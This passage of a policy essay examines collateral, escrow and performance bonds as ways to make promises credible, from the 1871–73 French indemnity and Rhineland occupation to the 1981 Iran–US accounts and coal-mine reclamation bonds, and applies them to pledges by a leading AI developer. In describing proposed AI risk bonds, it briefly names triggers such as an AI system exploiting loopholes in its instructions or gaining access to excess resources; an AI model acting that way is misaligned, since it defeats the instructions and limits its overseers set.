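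The agreement of 1872 was not generous. The Spectator reported that July that France could recover Marne and Haute-Marne for £20 million, about half a billion francs, and had until March 1875 to pay the rest. France could not station an army in the departments it recovered, and Germany could reoccupy them if France defaulted. France also did not gain the right to end the occupation at once by paying in full.

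France finished paying early by borrowing from the public. Its first loan, for two billion francs in June 1871, drew subscriptions for more than twice that sum. The second, for three billion in July 1872, drew more than thirteen times what the government wanted, according to Constanty's *Le prix à payer pour libérer le territoire*. Much of this demand was speculative, since the bonds paid well and buyers could spread their payments over many months. *L'Illustration* recorded that the last German garrison, about 5,000 men, marched out of Verdun on 13 September 1873.

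According to Devereux and Smith (2004) in *Transfer Problem Dynamics*, France paid Germany between 7% and 11% of its annual output in each of the three years. They describe the debt as almost free of default risk and note that the timetable for German withdrawal depended on payment.

### Why each step was worth taking

Suppose a debtor owes 5 billion and the creditor holds five provinces, each worth 1.5 billion to the debtor. If the creditor returns one province for each billion paid, the debtor always has more to recover than it still owes. Before the first payment it owes 5 billion and can recover land worth 7.5 billion, and before the last it owes 1 billion and can recover land worth 1.5 billion. But if the creditor returned three provinces after the first payment, the debtor would owe 4 billion for land worth 3 billion and would do better to stop paying.

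Releasing territory in steps limits the expropriation hazard, the risk that the creditor keeps both the money and the land, to one instalment at a time. If the creditor kept all five provinces until the final payment, the debtor would have an even stronger reason to finish paying, but it would have to hand over the whole 5 billion before recovering any land. The original terms had left the last 3 billion as one very large step, which the agreement of 1872 divided.

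Germany also had little to gain by staying. The preliminary peace let French officials run the occupied departments again and collect taxes there for the French government, and it barred German troops from requisitioning goods or money. But France had to feed the troops, so delay was expensive for France. This arrangement is close to Williamson's advice to post something that the holder does not want to keep.

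The interest rates give some idea of how much France wanted the land back. By Constanty's calculation, the government paid 5.92% on the second loan, which it used to clear a debt to Germany at 5%. On three billion francs, the difference was about 28 million a year, before bankers' fees. France saved the cost of feeding the garrison, but that was probably not the main attraction, since the government had made liberating the territory its first aim.

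The order of release also mattered. Germany first gave up the departments nearest Paris and kept those nearest its own border, which it could reinforce most easily. In the final agreement of March 1873, the French leader Adolphe Thiers insisted on recovering Belfort in July, before the last payment. Germany agreed but held Verdun instead, which, according to The Spectator, meant it could still march on Paris.

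France had good reason to pay even without an occupation, because Germany had just beaten it and could have resumed the war. The case therefore does not prove that the land alone secured the debt. But the occupation also gave Germany a way to respond to a late payment without starting another war, since its troops only had to stay where they were.

### Fifteen years on the Rhine

The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 also used occupation as security, but for a much wider set of promises. Allied troops were to hold the German land west of the Rhine, with bridgeheads across the river, for fifteen years from January 1920. If Germany complied, they would leave the zone around Cologne after five years, the zone around Coblenz after ten and the rest after fifteen. They could leave earlier if Germany met all its obligations, and return if it refused to pay reparations. The treaty also barred German soldiers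 and fortifications indefinitely from the whole area west of the river and a strip fifty kilometres wide to the east.

Each German withdrawal from France had followed a payment, whereas the Allied withdrawals from the Rhineland were scheduled by date, provided the Allies agreed among themselves that Germany had complied. The Rhineland occupation also had to secure both reparations and disarmament. Germany could in principle finish paying reparations, although the Allies set the total at 132 billion gold marks in 1921, most of it in bonds that few people expected Germany ever to redeem. But Germany had to stay disarmed indefinitely, and France would need that promise most after the troops had gone.

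German reparations in the 1920s came to about 2.5% of annual output, according to Devereux and Smith, far less than France had paid each year from 1871 to 1873. The size of the annual payments alone therefore doesn't explain Germany's failure to pay. The French debt was large, but taxpayers could see when it would end.

### The Ruhr, 1923

By January 1923 the Allied reparations commission had found, over British objections, that Germany was in default on deliveries of timber and coal. On 11 January French and Belgian troops entered the Ruhr valley, the centre of German coal and steel production. The French prime minister, Raymond Poincaré, called the Ruhr a *gage productif*, meaning security that would yield income while France held it.

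The occupation yielded very little at first. The German government told miners, railwaymen and officials not to cooperate, and printed money to support them. France and Belgium had to bring in their own staff to run the railways, and they expelled more than 100,000 people from the occupied areas. Clashes with the troops killed more than a hundred Germans. The mark, already weak, collapsed, and in September Germany called off the resistance.

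The coal and other receipts eventually more than covered the direct cost of the operation, but the wider cost to France was heavier. The franc fell sharply, and in March 1924 the government had to borrow from the American bank J.P. Morgan. Britain and the United States wanted a settlement, and France was in no position to refuse one. Under the Dawes Plan of 1924, Germany received a foreign loan and an easier schedule of payments. France and Belgium agreed to leave the Ruhr and did so by August 1925. It also became much harder for France to declare a default and impose penalties on its own.

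A farm or a mine is poor collateral if the people who work it obey the debtor. The same may be true of a data centre on foreign soil if the company that built it controls the software and employs the engineers. The occupation also complicates Friedman's suggestion that a holder should build a reputation for carrying out its threats. France carried out its threat, but everyone learned how much it had cost, so another such seizure looked less likely.

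### Early release and the march of 1936

The Allies used the withdrawal schedule as leverage once. They were due to leave Cologne in January 1925 but stayed another year because their inspectors had found that Germany was breaking the limits on its army. By the time they left, Germany had signed the Locarno treaties, in which it voluntarily accepted its western border and the demilitarised zone, and relations had improved.

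The last withdrawal was agreed at The Hague in August 1929. Germany accepted the Young Plan, which set reparations payments until 1988, and France agreed to leave the Rhineland by the end of June 1930, four and a half years early. Britain wanted its own troops home in any case, and France did not want to stay on without it. France therefore gave up the last occupied German land in return for a promise of money, whereas Germany had kept some French land until it received the money in 1873. Germany paid under the new plan for about a year. In the summer of 1931 an American proposal suspended payments because of the Depression, and they never properly resumed. By then France had no territory left to withhold, though it would probably have lost most of the money even if its troops had stayed.

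The demilitarised zone remained, and only Germany's restraint kept it empty. On 7 March 1936 Hitler sent in roughly 20,000 soldiers, of whom about 3,000 crossed to the west bank of the Rhine. French generals greatly overestimated the force and told ministers that driving it out would require general mobilisation. France was weeks from an election, the franc was weak again, and Britain would not fight over the Rhineland. The League of Nations condemned the breach, but nobody acted on the condemnation.

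Most historians think France could still have won that spring. If so, France became unwilling to enforce the treaty while it was still strong enough to do so. Once Germany had fortified the border, attacking from the west became much harder, and France could do less to help its allies in eastern Europe.

### Powell's condition

In 1919, Germany had about 60 million people to France's 40 million, and more heavy industry. France saw that Germany would be strong again by the time it had to keep any promise about the distant future. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell explains why promises fail in such circumstances even when both sides know all the facts.

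Suppose two states can share benefits worth 100, of which 10 arrive this year and 90 later. A war at either date would leave 80 for the winner. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning this year, so fighting now is worth 48 to it and 32 to its rising rival. By next year the rival's chance will rise from 40% to 75%, so fighting then will be worth 60 to it.

To avoid war, the rising state can hand over all 10 of this year's benefits and promise a generous share of the 90 that come later. But next year it will not settle for less than 60, because it could get that by fighting. The declining state can therefore count on at most 10 now and 30 later, or 40 in all. It does better to fight now for 48, even though the war destroys 20 that the two could have shared.

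Let W₀ stand for what the rising side could get by fighting now, W₁ for what it could get by fighting later, and S for the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. Peaceful bargaining breaks down if

W₁ − W₀ > S.

In the example, the shift in power is 60 − 32, or 28, and the surplus is 20. If the rising state's chance grew only to 60%, the shift would be 16. The rising state could then credibly offer up to 52, and the declining state would have no reason to fight.

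Anything that lets the rising state commit to giving more reduces the problem, and Powell mentions access to capital markets and foreign aid. Here, a transfer worth a little more than 8 would be enough, provided the rising state could never take it back. Collateral can also make up the shortfall, but only on the same condition. If the rising state could recover the asset by force next year, the declining state would gain only a year's use of it.

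In 1919 France dropped its demand for permanent control of the Rhine in exchange for British and American promises to defend France. The United States Senate never approved the American promise, so the British one lapsed too.

The years that followed fit Powell's argument only in part. In 1923 France was the stronger side and acted, but it used its strength to collect a debt and then withdrew, which left the long-run balance much as it was. In 1936 it did not act. France had lost well over a million men in the last war and expected another to be very destructive, which can explain its inaction, because the more destructive a war would be, the larger the surplus from avoiding it. But French generals also misjudged the German force they faced, and Powell's model leaves out mistakes of that kind. He cites Britain after the German occupation of Czechoslovakia as a case of a state deciding that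 it would rather fight than appease, but by then the balance was much worse.

Powell admits that the mechanism requires a shift in power that may look implausibly large. It has to exceed the whole surplus, and a declining state can usually arm itself to offset part of the shift. The best statistical evidence comes from American state politics, where a party can lose its majority by losing a few seats, and parties try to lock in their policies beforehand. Sudden, very large shifts between states are rarer, but people fear one from a decisive advantage in AI, so this doubt about the model matters less for AI than for most wars.

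### A frontrunner and its holder

A government holding collateral from an AI developer could end up releasing it early, as France did when it left the Rhineland in 1930. The developer grows while the collateral stays the same size, enforcement disrupts the government's own economy, and allies or voters want the dispute to end. The developer then offers a new promise in return for early release. Fixed release dates make early release easier, because the government must justify keeping the collateral past each date. Under a schedule like the one France faced after 1871, which tied withdrawal to payment, the developer must first show that it has kept its pledge.

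Powell's condition also suggests that a government may want to act before the developer has broken any promise. It could withdraw permits or take control of the company while courts and police still have the upper hand. This would usually do far less damage than a war, which makes early action more tempting. When a conflict would do little damage, avoiding it preserves only a small surplus, which even a modest shift in power can exceed. A developer that expected such treatment would have reason to hide its progress.

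An AI developer could hide a shift in power more easily than Germany could. Germany marched into the Rhineland seventeen years after the Treaty of Versailles, and had announced conscription a year before that. France knew the size of both countries' populations, and its allies had inspectors in Germany for much of the 1920s. An AI developer might gain a lead within months, without having released its best system. A government that does not see the shift coming cannot act early, and may go on returning collateral to a developer that no longer needs to keep its word.

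In other respects the government is in a better position than France was. France could not dissolve Germany, and German workers could refuse to dig coal. A company depends on its home government's courts for its contracts and property, and that government can act without the agreement of three or four allies. The government keeps this advantage as long as the company's dominance is no more than economic.

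The French schedule would be hard to copy for a pledge about what happens after the AI race. France paid the whole indemnity in under three years, while Germany was still the stronger side, but a developer's promise to share its winnings falls due only after power has shifted to the developer. Releasing collateral in stages suits promises that a developer can keep before then, such as meeting a safety standard before each expansion. For later promises, the holder would have to keep most of the collateral until well after the developer had won, and still be able to hold on to it.

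## Escrow between enemies: the Iran–United States accounts of 1981

In escrow, a third party holds the asset and releases it under conditions agreed in advance. Charles V, by contrast, held the French princes himself, and Germany and the Allies occupied the land that secured their claims. Iran and the United States used escrow in January 1981 to exchange 52 captives for billions of dollars, when neither government would rely on the other's word. The exchange was over within days. The two governments also set up a second account to pay claims against Iran that would take many years to settle. This account worked well until 1992, when Iran stopped adding money to it.

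### Fifty-two captives and $7.955 billion

Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979. Ten days later President Jimmy Carter froze the Iranian government's assets, including deposits at the foreign branches of American banks. The captives were hostages in the everyday sense, since nobody had handed them over to guarantee a promise. By late 1980 both governments wanted to trade the captives for the frozen assets, but if Iran freed the captives first, the United States could keep the assets, and if the United States released the assets first, Iran could keep the captives and ask for more.

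Algeria agreed to act as intermediary. According to the Stimson Center's *Lessons Learned Covering the Iran Hostage Crisis*, Algerian officials worked separately with the Americans and the Iranians, who also signed the agreement separately. What is usually called the Algiers Accords took the form of the *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981), so neither enemy had to sign a contract with the other.

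The United States had to move the money before Iran released the hostages. Carter ordered the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to transfer Iran's gold and other assets to the Bank of England, and American banks had to send the Iranian deposits at their foreign branches. The Bank of England held the assets in escrow in the name of Algeria's central bank. Time wrote that Iran would probably trust the Bank of England, which had protested loudly against the freeze. Once the escrow held $7.955 billion, including about $940 million in gold, Iran had to let the hostages leave at once. Algeria's government would then certify to its central bank that all 52 had safely left Iran, and the central bank would order the release of the money.

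Algeria had to certify only that the hostages had left Iran, which anyone at the airport could confirm. It did not have to judge whether either government was sincere or the bargain was fair. Either side could withdraw on 72 hours' notice until Algeria issued the certificate.

| What happens | Where the money goes |
|---|---|
| Algeria certifies that the captives have left | To Iran and its bank creditors |
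| The United States gives notice, but Algeria certifies within 72 hours | To Iran and its bank creditors |
| The United States gives notice, and 72 hours pass without a certificate | Back to the United States |
| Iran gives notice before Algeria certifies | Back to the United States |

If the United States had been able to cancel at once, it could have taken the money back while the hostages' plane was in the air. The notice period gave Iran three days to release the hostages and still receive the money.

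The captives flew out of Tehran on 20 January. On Algeria's instructions, the Bank of England then sent $3.667 billion, 46% of the money in escrow, to New York to repay loans that groups of banks had made to Iran. The payment was later recorded by the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1986), an arbitration court that the Accords had created in The Hague. Another $1.418 billion stayed in escrow to cover disputed bank debts and interest. Iran's central bank was entitled to the remaining $2.87 billion or so, 36% of the total.

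Time's *Hostage Breakthrough* explains that the parties held some money back because Iranian negotiators and the American banks disagreed about the size of the loans and the interest on the frozen deposits. Settling those sums first could have kept the hostages in Tehran for months. The Accords instead gave each bank 30 days to agree a figure with Iran's central bank, after which either side could go to arbitration. Any money left over would go to Iran. Because the sums that required judgement were set aside, the rest of the exchange could depend on a single fact.

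### The Security Account

American companies and citizens were also suing Iran over broken contracts and confiscated property, and some had persuaded American courts to freeze Iranian assets until judgment. The United States agreed to end these lawsuits and send the claims to the Tribunal. Iran and the United States each appointed a third of the arbitrators, and those arbitrators chose the rest. The claimants could no longer rely on court freezes of Iranian assets in America, so they needed another assurance that Iran would pay.

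The Security Account held Iranian money to pay the Tribunal's awards against Iran. It was to receive half of each transfer of Iranian deposits from banks inside the United States until it held $1 billion. In August 1981 the United States sent $2.038 billion to a Dutch bank, which put $1 billion into the account and passed the rest to Iran. Iran never had to hand over the opening deposit, because the money was already out of its reach. But whenever the balance fell below $500 million, Iran had to refill it promptly to that level. This duty was to last until the Tribunal's president certified that all awards against Iran had been satisfied, when Iran would get back whatever remained.

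The Dutch bank held the money, Algeria's central bank acted as escrow agent, and the Tribunal decided the claims, so no single institution controlled the account. A Dutch treaty text on Overheid.nl gives the Algerian central bank immunity from Dutch lawsuits about the funds, which made it harder for Iran's other creditors to reach the money. When the two governments disagreed over the interest, the Tribunal gave it to neither and kept it in a separate account that Iran could use to refill the main one.

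Payments to American claimants eventually exceeded $2 billion. Refills and interest must have supplied at least half of that, since the account had opened with $1 billion. In 1990 the governments agreed on a lump sum for claims under $250,000. The Justice Department's *Completed Programs* lists 3,066 of these small claims, of which 1,066 succeeded. The successful claimants received all their principal and about 35% of the interest.

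### Iran stops refilling

Iran refilled the account for years. On 5 November 1992, after several large awards, the balance fell to $253.6 million, and this time Iran did not restore it. The United States brought the matter to the Tribunal the following September. A settlement in 1996 added some money from another account, but not enough to reach the minimum.

The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000) sets out both sides' arguments. Iran's lawyers argued that the account existed only to pay awards and already held enough to do so. By their count, only two private claims remained, for no more than $62 million before interest. They also blamed lower oil prices, the war with Iraq and hostile American conduct for Iran's reduced ability to pay. Iran's chief negotiator in 1981 testified that the account had been a voluntary gesture to show that the new regime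 honoured its obligations. An American lawyer who had helped draft the Accords replied that the United States had asked for security. The American side also quoted an Iranian message of December 1980 proposing a guarantee that would "never drop below $500 million".

The Tribunal ruled that Iran had been in breach since late 1992. It noted that nobody could know whether a smaller balance was enough without deciding every remaining case. The fixed minimum meant the parties did not need to make that estimate, and they could have written a guarantee that shrank with the claims if they had wanted one.

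Even so, the Tribunal declined to order Iran to refill the account, because it expected Iran to comply. In his concurring opinion, Richard M. Mosk (2000) agreed that stating this expectation should be enough. Assadollah Noori, an Iranian arbitrator, called the $500 million level "unnecessary and irrational".

Iran did not comply, and the United States returned to The Hague. In *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004), the arbitrators of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal "requested" that Iran refill the account. They explained that they usually phrased their orders as requests, and added that they had no power to enforce their decisions.

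The money in the Security Account secured the awards, but Iran had put up no asset to back its promise to refill the account. Iran kept the use of roughly $246 million by not refilling it. It did not forfeit the existing balance and would still receive whatever was left at the end.

The United States twice asked the Tribunal to impose a penalty on Iran. It first proposed paying any award it owed Iran into the account until the balance reached $500 million. Later it asked the Tribunal to suspend Iran's claims until Iran complied. Either measure would have put something Iran wanted at risk, but the Tribunal refused both.

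The breach seems to have done the claimants no harm. At the 2003 hearing, Iran's representative said that no private American claim remained unpaid. Iran had also promised to add money if an award required it. The breach may therefore reflect bad faith less than a badly designed minimum, which stayed at $500 million while the claims shrank. Germany, by contrast, had returned French territory as France's debt fell. An AI developer's temptation to break its pledge would probably grow over time, so a missed payment could do much more damage.

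### A keeper and a trigger for an AI pledge

The keeper for an AI pledge should be outside the frontrunner's control and have no claim to the money. The central bank of a third country could hold it. So could the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which serves central banks and has treaty protection against the seizure of its deposits. Several keepers could each hold part of the money, so that the frontrunner would gain less by corrupting or intimidating any one of them. As in 1981, a different body should certify the facts, and arbitrators should settle disputes.

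A promise to share profits has a fairly simple trigger. The keeper could return part of the deposit each year once the recipients' banks confirmed receiving the promised percentage of audited profits. For a safety pledge, an outside laboratory could certify that it had run a specified test before a model's release, but certifying that the model was safe would require the kind of judgement that the Algerian certificate avoided.

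A promise not to dominate other countries is much harder to tie to a single event that inspectors can certify. They could certify that they had visited certain data centres, but the winner of an AI race might admit them and still use its power elsewhere. Escrow is therefore best suited to promises about money.

The contract must also specify what happens if nobody issues a certificate. Under the Accords, the money was to go back to the United States if its notice expired before the certificate was issued. An AI developer with a similar clause could recover its deposit by keeping the inspectors out. Instead, the developer should automatically forfeit its deposit unless it obtains a certificate in time. Because a hostile certifier could then make the developer lose its deposit by staying silent, the developer would need a right of appeal to arbitrators, some chosen by neither side.

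### Keeping up with a growing temptation

Suppose a developer would gain 40 billion dollars by breaking its pledge, and the contract requires a deposit of 1.25 times the gain, or 50 billion. Unlike Iran, the developer forfeits the whole balance if it misses a top-up. If the gain rises to 48 billion before the next check, refusing to pay would forfeit 50 billion for a gain of 48 billion, so the developer raises the deposit to 60 billion and expects to recover the money later. But if the gain jumps to 60 billion, the developer can refuse the top-up, break its pledge, lose the 50 billion and end up 10 billion ahead.

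More generally, let m be the required ratio of the deposit to the gain from cheating, and let g₁ and g₂ be the gain at one check and at the next. The developer will make the top-up only if

m × g₁ > g₂.

The gain must therefore grow by a factor of less than m between checks. If m is 1.25, annual checks are enough when the gain grows by less than 25% a year. Monthly checks are enough for growth of just under 25% a month, which compounds to about fourteenfold in a year, provided the developer can find the cash. Neither schedule helps if a breakthrough multiplies the gain overnight, because the new deposit that the contract then requires cannot deter the developer until it is paid.

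The parties could also collect the money without relying on the developer to pay it. In 1981 the Dutch bank took the Security Account's share before the money reached Iran. A developer's large customers could likewise pay through the keeper, which would retain a percentage and forward the rest. To avoid the deduction, the developer would have to persuade its customers to pay it directly, which a court could forbid. This arrangement works if the developer is economically dominant, but not if it has a decisive advantage.

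### A keeper that depends on the winner

A more recent exchange of prisoners for Iranian money shows the risk of choosing a keeper with close ties to one side. In September 2023 Iran let five Americans leave after $6 billion of its oil revenue moved from South Korea to Qatar, where Iran could spend the money on food, medicine and similar goods. After Hamas attacked Israel that October, American officials said they had agreed with Qatar to block Iran's access to the funds.

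In June 2026 the two governments were working on a plan to let Iran use the money for humanitarian purchases, according to *US, Qatar weigh releasing billions in frozen cash to Iran* (The News International, 2026). Later that month, *Iran claims $6 Billion of frozen resources to be released from Qatar* (Subash, 2026) reported that Iran's president had announced the money's return, but American officials said no frozen assets had been released. *Iran-Qatar Talks Focus on $6B Frozen Assets, US MoU Breaches* (2026), published on 2 July, reported that negotiators in Doha had been discussing the release of part of the money.

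Qatar hosts the largest American military base in the Middle East and relies on the United States for its defence. That dependence may not have decided the matter, since Qatar may have had its own reasons to agree, and the original arrangement already gave Washington a say over how Iran spent the money. But the Americans got their people back while they could still influence the final payment, whereas in 1981 the Algerian certificate ended their control.

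A government with a decisive advantage could go much further. It could threaten to attack the keeper's country or to withdraw military protection from it, or it could cut the keeper off from the banks it uses to make payments. The United States already has some of this power, because banks settle most large dollar payments through American institutions. An escrow that secured an American pledge would be safer in gold or other currencies, but only against financial pressure.

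The winner could also pressure the beneficiaries instead of the keeper. In March 1939, days after German troops occupied Prague, the directors of the Czechoslovak central bank signed an order under German pressure for the Bank for International Settlements to transfer about 23 tonnes of gold to Germany's central bank. The gold was in London, out of reach of German troops, but the order was formally valid and the Bank for International Settlements carried it out. A dominant AI power could pressure a country that was supposed to receive its profits into signing a similar order. The contract could require the keeper to ignore orders given under duress, but the keeper would then have to decide whether a government was acting freely and, if not, defy the winner.

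The Bank of England had a much easier task in 1981 than the holder of collateral for an AI pledge would have. The Bank had to hold the main deposit only until the hostages had left Iran, and their return did not make the United States any more powerful. The holder of an AI developer's collateral might have to resist pressure from the winner of the AI race while its own country came to rely on the winner's technology as well as its protection.

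## Performance bonds: mine clean-up in the United States and the bonds proposed for AI developers

Iran could stop refilling the Security Account because it forfeited nothing by doing so. Federal law has been stricter with American coal companies since 1977, requiring them to post a bond for restoring the land before they receive a mining permit and to add to it before they start digging in each new area. Several writers have proposed bonds for AI developers, or liability rules with a similar effect. Most of these proposals deal with accidents, and a bond that pays accident victims may do little to stop a developer from deliberately breaking a pledge.

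### Guaranteeing a mine clean-up

Restoring a strip mine means refilling the pits, reshaping the ground and replanting it. This work is expensive and comes after the company has sold the coal, so a mining company has much the same time-inconsistency problem as the winner of an AI race. The *Performance bonds* section of the U.S. Code therefore requires a bond large enough to pay for the regulator to finish the restoration if the company does not. The regulator adjusts the amount as the mine grows or the expected cost changes. According to *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, a company must also show that the new vegetation has survived for five years in wetter places and ten in drier ones.

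A mining company can pay a surety, usually an insurance firm, to guarantee that the land will be restored. If the company doesn't restore it, the surety must pay the regulator or, if the regulator agrees, do the work itself. The company can instead hand over collateral, such as cash, government bonds or a claim on real estate. Some states also accept a self-bond, which is the company's own promise to pay, backed only by its own finances. In 2017 regulators held $7.8 billion of surety bonds, $1.2 billion of collateral and $1.2 billion of self-bonds.

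Between July 2007 and June 2016, mining companies in the United States forfeited more than 450 clean-up guarantees. The money covered the clean-up in about 52% of cases and fell short in 22%, and regulators did not yet know the outcome in the rest. The guarantee was therefore too small in about three out of ten cases with a known outcome, even though mine clean-up is a familiar job and engineers can estimate its cost. Some companies had departed from their mining plans, and others had polluted water in ways nobody had allowed for.

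A surety has its own money at risk, so it looks closely at a company's finances and often asks for collateral. *Now is the time to end self-bonding* (Cohn, 2018), a report for a network of community groups in the American West, gives the example of Cloud Peak Energy. In July 2016 the company's sureties required collateral worth 15% of its new bonds. Fifteen months later, when the company and the coal market were in better shape, they required only 5.5%. A surety that has to pay can normally claim the money back from the company, so a solvent company still bears the loss.

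### Self-bonds in bankruptcy

A company that wants to self-bond must pass a financial test, such as an "A" credit rating or a net worth of at least $10 million. Its self-bonds may not exceed a quarter of its tangible net worth in the United States. When federal officials wrote these rules in 1983, they thought some coal companies were so financially sound that bankruptcy was unlikely. Between August 2015 and April 2016, the country's three largest coal companies filed for bankruptcy. By Cohn's count, Alpha Natural Resources had $655 million of self-bonds, Arch Coal $486 million and Peabody Energy $1.2 billion.

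The financial tests gave almost no warning. Wyoming approved Arch for self-bonding again in September 2015 (American Geosciences Institute, 2016), and Arch filed for bankruptcy four months later. Peabody started applying to renew its self-bonds 13 days before it filed for bankruptcy. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Report of Coal Self-Bonding in Wyoming* (2018) found that Peabody had submitted nothing false and still qualified. The subsidiary that guaranteed the bonds had healthy accounts, and Wyoming law did not let officials consider anything more recent than the year-end figures. But the subsidiary had also guaranteed its parent's debts, so the two went into bankruptcy together, as Cohn explains.

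Even regulators who saw trouble coming could do little about it. In 2015 Wyoming ordered Alpha to replace $411 million of self-bonds. Such an order can hasten the bankruptcy it is supposed to guard against, because a struggling company has to use scarce cash to obtain a surety bond. Alpha cited the demands of state regulators when it filed for bankruptcy. Wyoming then let it keep mining without a valid guarantee, reasoning that a working mine was more likely to pay for its own clean-up. In the meantime the state accepted a priority claim of $61 million, about 15% of the original sum. Taxpayers for Common Sense, which campaigns against wasteful public spending, reports a similar ratio for Arch, with $75 million secured out of $485 million.

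All three companies eventually agreed to replace their self-bonds, Alpha about 17 months after Wyoming's order. Insurance Journal's *Arch Coal Ends Self-Bonding, Agrees to Fund Future Mine Cleanups* (2016) reported that Arch had to do so within 15 days of its exit plan taking effect. Peabody Energy (2017) arranged $1.26 billion of surety bonds and another $14.5 million through a state bond pool. But the states escaped a large bill only because the companies stayed in business. Other creditors of the industry did worse. Macey and Salovaara calculate in *Bankruptcy as Bailout* that four of the largest coal companies used bankruptcy to shed almost $5.2 billion of environmental and retiree liabilities between 2012 and 2017.

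The federal mining regulator, OSMRE (2016), advised states to stop accepting new self-bonds, but withdrew the advice the following year. GAO then urged Congress to consider abolishing self-bonding. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Bond and Insurance Requirements for Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations* still had a section on it in January 2026.

### Wrong-way collateral

A self-bond is a coal company's own promise to pay for clean-up. It is about the purest example of wrong-way collateral, because the regulator needs the money when the company cannot pay, and by then the promise is worth very little. Peabody valued its land and coal at $10.3 billion before bankruptcy and $3.8 billion afterwards. A surety can still pay when the coal price falls, unless it has guaranteed too many coal companies.

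The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, does not let a bank count collateral whose value depends heavily on the borrower's own financial health, so a borrower's own shares and bonds do not count.

An AI developer's self-bond could fail in two ways. A catastrophic accident would cause the developer's share price to collapse and bring many lawsuits, so its promise to pay would fail much as a coal company's did. If the developer instead won the AI race, it would be enormously wealthy but hard to force to pay.

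Even in bankruptcy, the coal companies had some bargaining power. They could threaten to close and leave the states with the whole clean-up bill, so they were able to keep mining with a fraction of the security they owed.

### What the AI proposals would do

*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) adapts the catastrophe bond, which insurers use to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. Investors buy the bond, their money goes into escrow and an AI developer pays them for taking the risk. If a harm described in the bond's terms occurs, the victims receive some or all of the money. Otherwise the investors get it back.

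The developer would write its own description of that harm, because Papyshev and colleagues think no regulator or scholar could list every way an AI system might misbehave. The description might cover a system that exploits loopholes in its instructions or keeps making false statements where accuracy matters. Independent auditors would rate the developer's risk management, and a riskier developer would have to offer investors a higher return.

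Their model shows how steeply that return could rise. An investor can put one unit of money into a safe asset that pays back r, or into an AI risk bond that pays back R unless the harm occurs, in which case she loses everything. Let q be the chance of that loss and a her aversion to risk. The two investments are equally attractive when

(1 − q)(1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar).

Suppose the safe asset earns 4%, so that r is 1.04, and a is 1. A bond with a 2% chance of loss must earn about 7.8%, and one with a 10% chance must earn about 26.7%. If the chance of loss is above roughly 35%, no return is high enough to sell the bond. A developer can lower q by making its system safer. Explaining the system better usually lowers q too, because investors then worry less about very bad outcomes.

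The equation also points to a problem with letting developers write the triggers. Investors lose money only when the trigger is met, so a narrow trigger lowers q and makes the bond cheaper to issue. Papyshev and colleagues, however, expect investors to demand more from a developer whose trigger is too narrow or too lenient. The narrow wording would hurt future victims, who have no say in the price. Auditors could give such a bond a poor rating, but investors would have no obvious reason to care.

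Reti and Weil (2026) propose a similar bond in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*. The payout could depend on a court's award of damages, which would be accurate but slow, or on a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources. It could also depend on total losses across the industry. Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want four to six times that amount on top, so a developer would pay 10% to 14% of the cover a year. Five developers paying $10 million each could then support roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover. An index of safety practices would raise or lower each developer's payments.

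*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Ben Gil Friedman, 2025) proposes a scheme in which developers would in effect guarantee one another. If one caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the others would have to pay the rest. A formula based on figures such as computing power and AI revenue would estimate each company's risk and set its share. Suppose the damages are $500 billion and the responsible company can pay $300 billion. Three rivals with risk scores of 5, 3 and 2 would owe $100 billion, $60 billion and $40 billion. The arrangement would give developers a reason to watch one another and to share safety tools.

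In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures to adopt. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Harm would count as catastrophic if it included at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims could recover the full amount from any frontier developer that had helped build the model, and that developer could then seek contributions from the others.

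The bill does not require developers to post a bond or buy insurance, so victims would have to rely on whatever the company still owned. In April, Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reported that OpenAI was backing a different approach, an Illinois bill that would shield developers from some lawsuits over harm on a similar scale if they had not acted recklessly and had published safety reports.

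| Proposal | Who pays | What triggers the loss | Who receives the money | How much it could cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk bonds | Investors put up the principal, and the developer pays them a return | A harm that the developer has defined in the bond | Victims | As much as investors will buy |
| AI catastrophe bonds | Investors put up the principal, and the developer pays 10–14% a year | A court award, a measurable event or industry-wide losses | Victims | $350–500 million at first, perhaps $3–5 billion later |
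| Shared residual liability | Other frontier developers, after the event | Damages that the responsible developer cannot pay | Victims | The combined wealth of the frontier developers |
| Strict-liability model bill | The developers that built the model, after the event | Harm above the bill's thresholds | Victims, plus penalties to the state | Whatever those developers own at the time |

### Paying for accidents and punishing a breach

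Accident victims need money quickly, whoever it comes from, so it makes sense to spread the cost over many investors and make more money available. A bond behind a pledge, however, has to make a deliberate breach unprofitable, and it can do that only if the developer itself bears the loss.

The developer in the earlier examples would gain 40 billion dollars by breaking its pledge. If it had deposited a bond of 50 billion itself, breaking the pledge would leave it 10 billion worse off. But if investors had put up the money in return for 10% a year, they would lose the 50 billion and the developer would keep its entire gain.

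The annual payments of 5 billion would not deter the developer either, because it has to make them while it keeps its pledge and they stop when the bond pays out. A law could require the developer to replace the bond at a higher price. If the new rate were 14%, it would pay an extra 2 billion a year, or 20 billion over ten years, and would still gain 20 billion by breaking its pledge.

Investors would probably anticipate this. Issuing a bond does not make a hurricane more likely, but a developer decides whether to break its pledge. Investors who expected the winner of the race to renege would demand a very high return or refuse to buy. If they accepted a low return, a government might learn something useful about the developer from their confidence, but the bond would still not bind the developer. Liability insurers have a similar worry and usually exclude harm that a policyholder causes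 on purpose.

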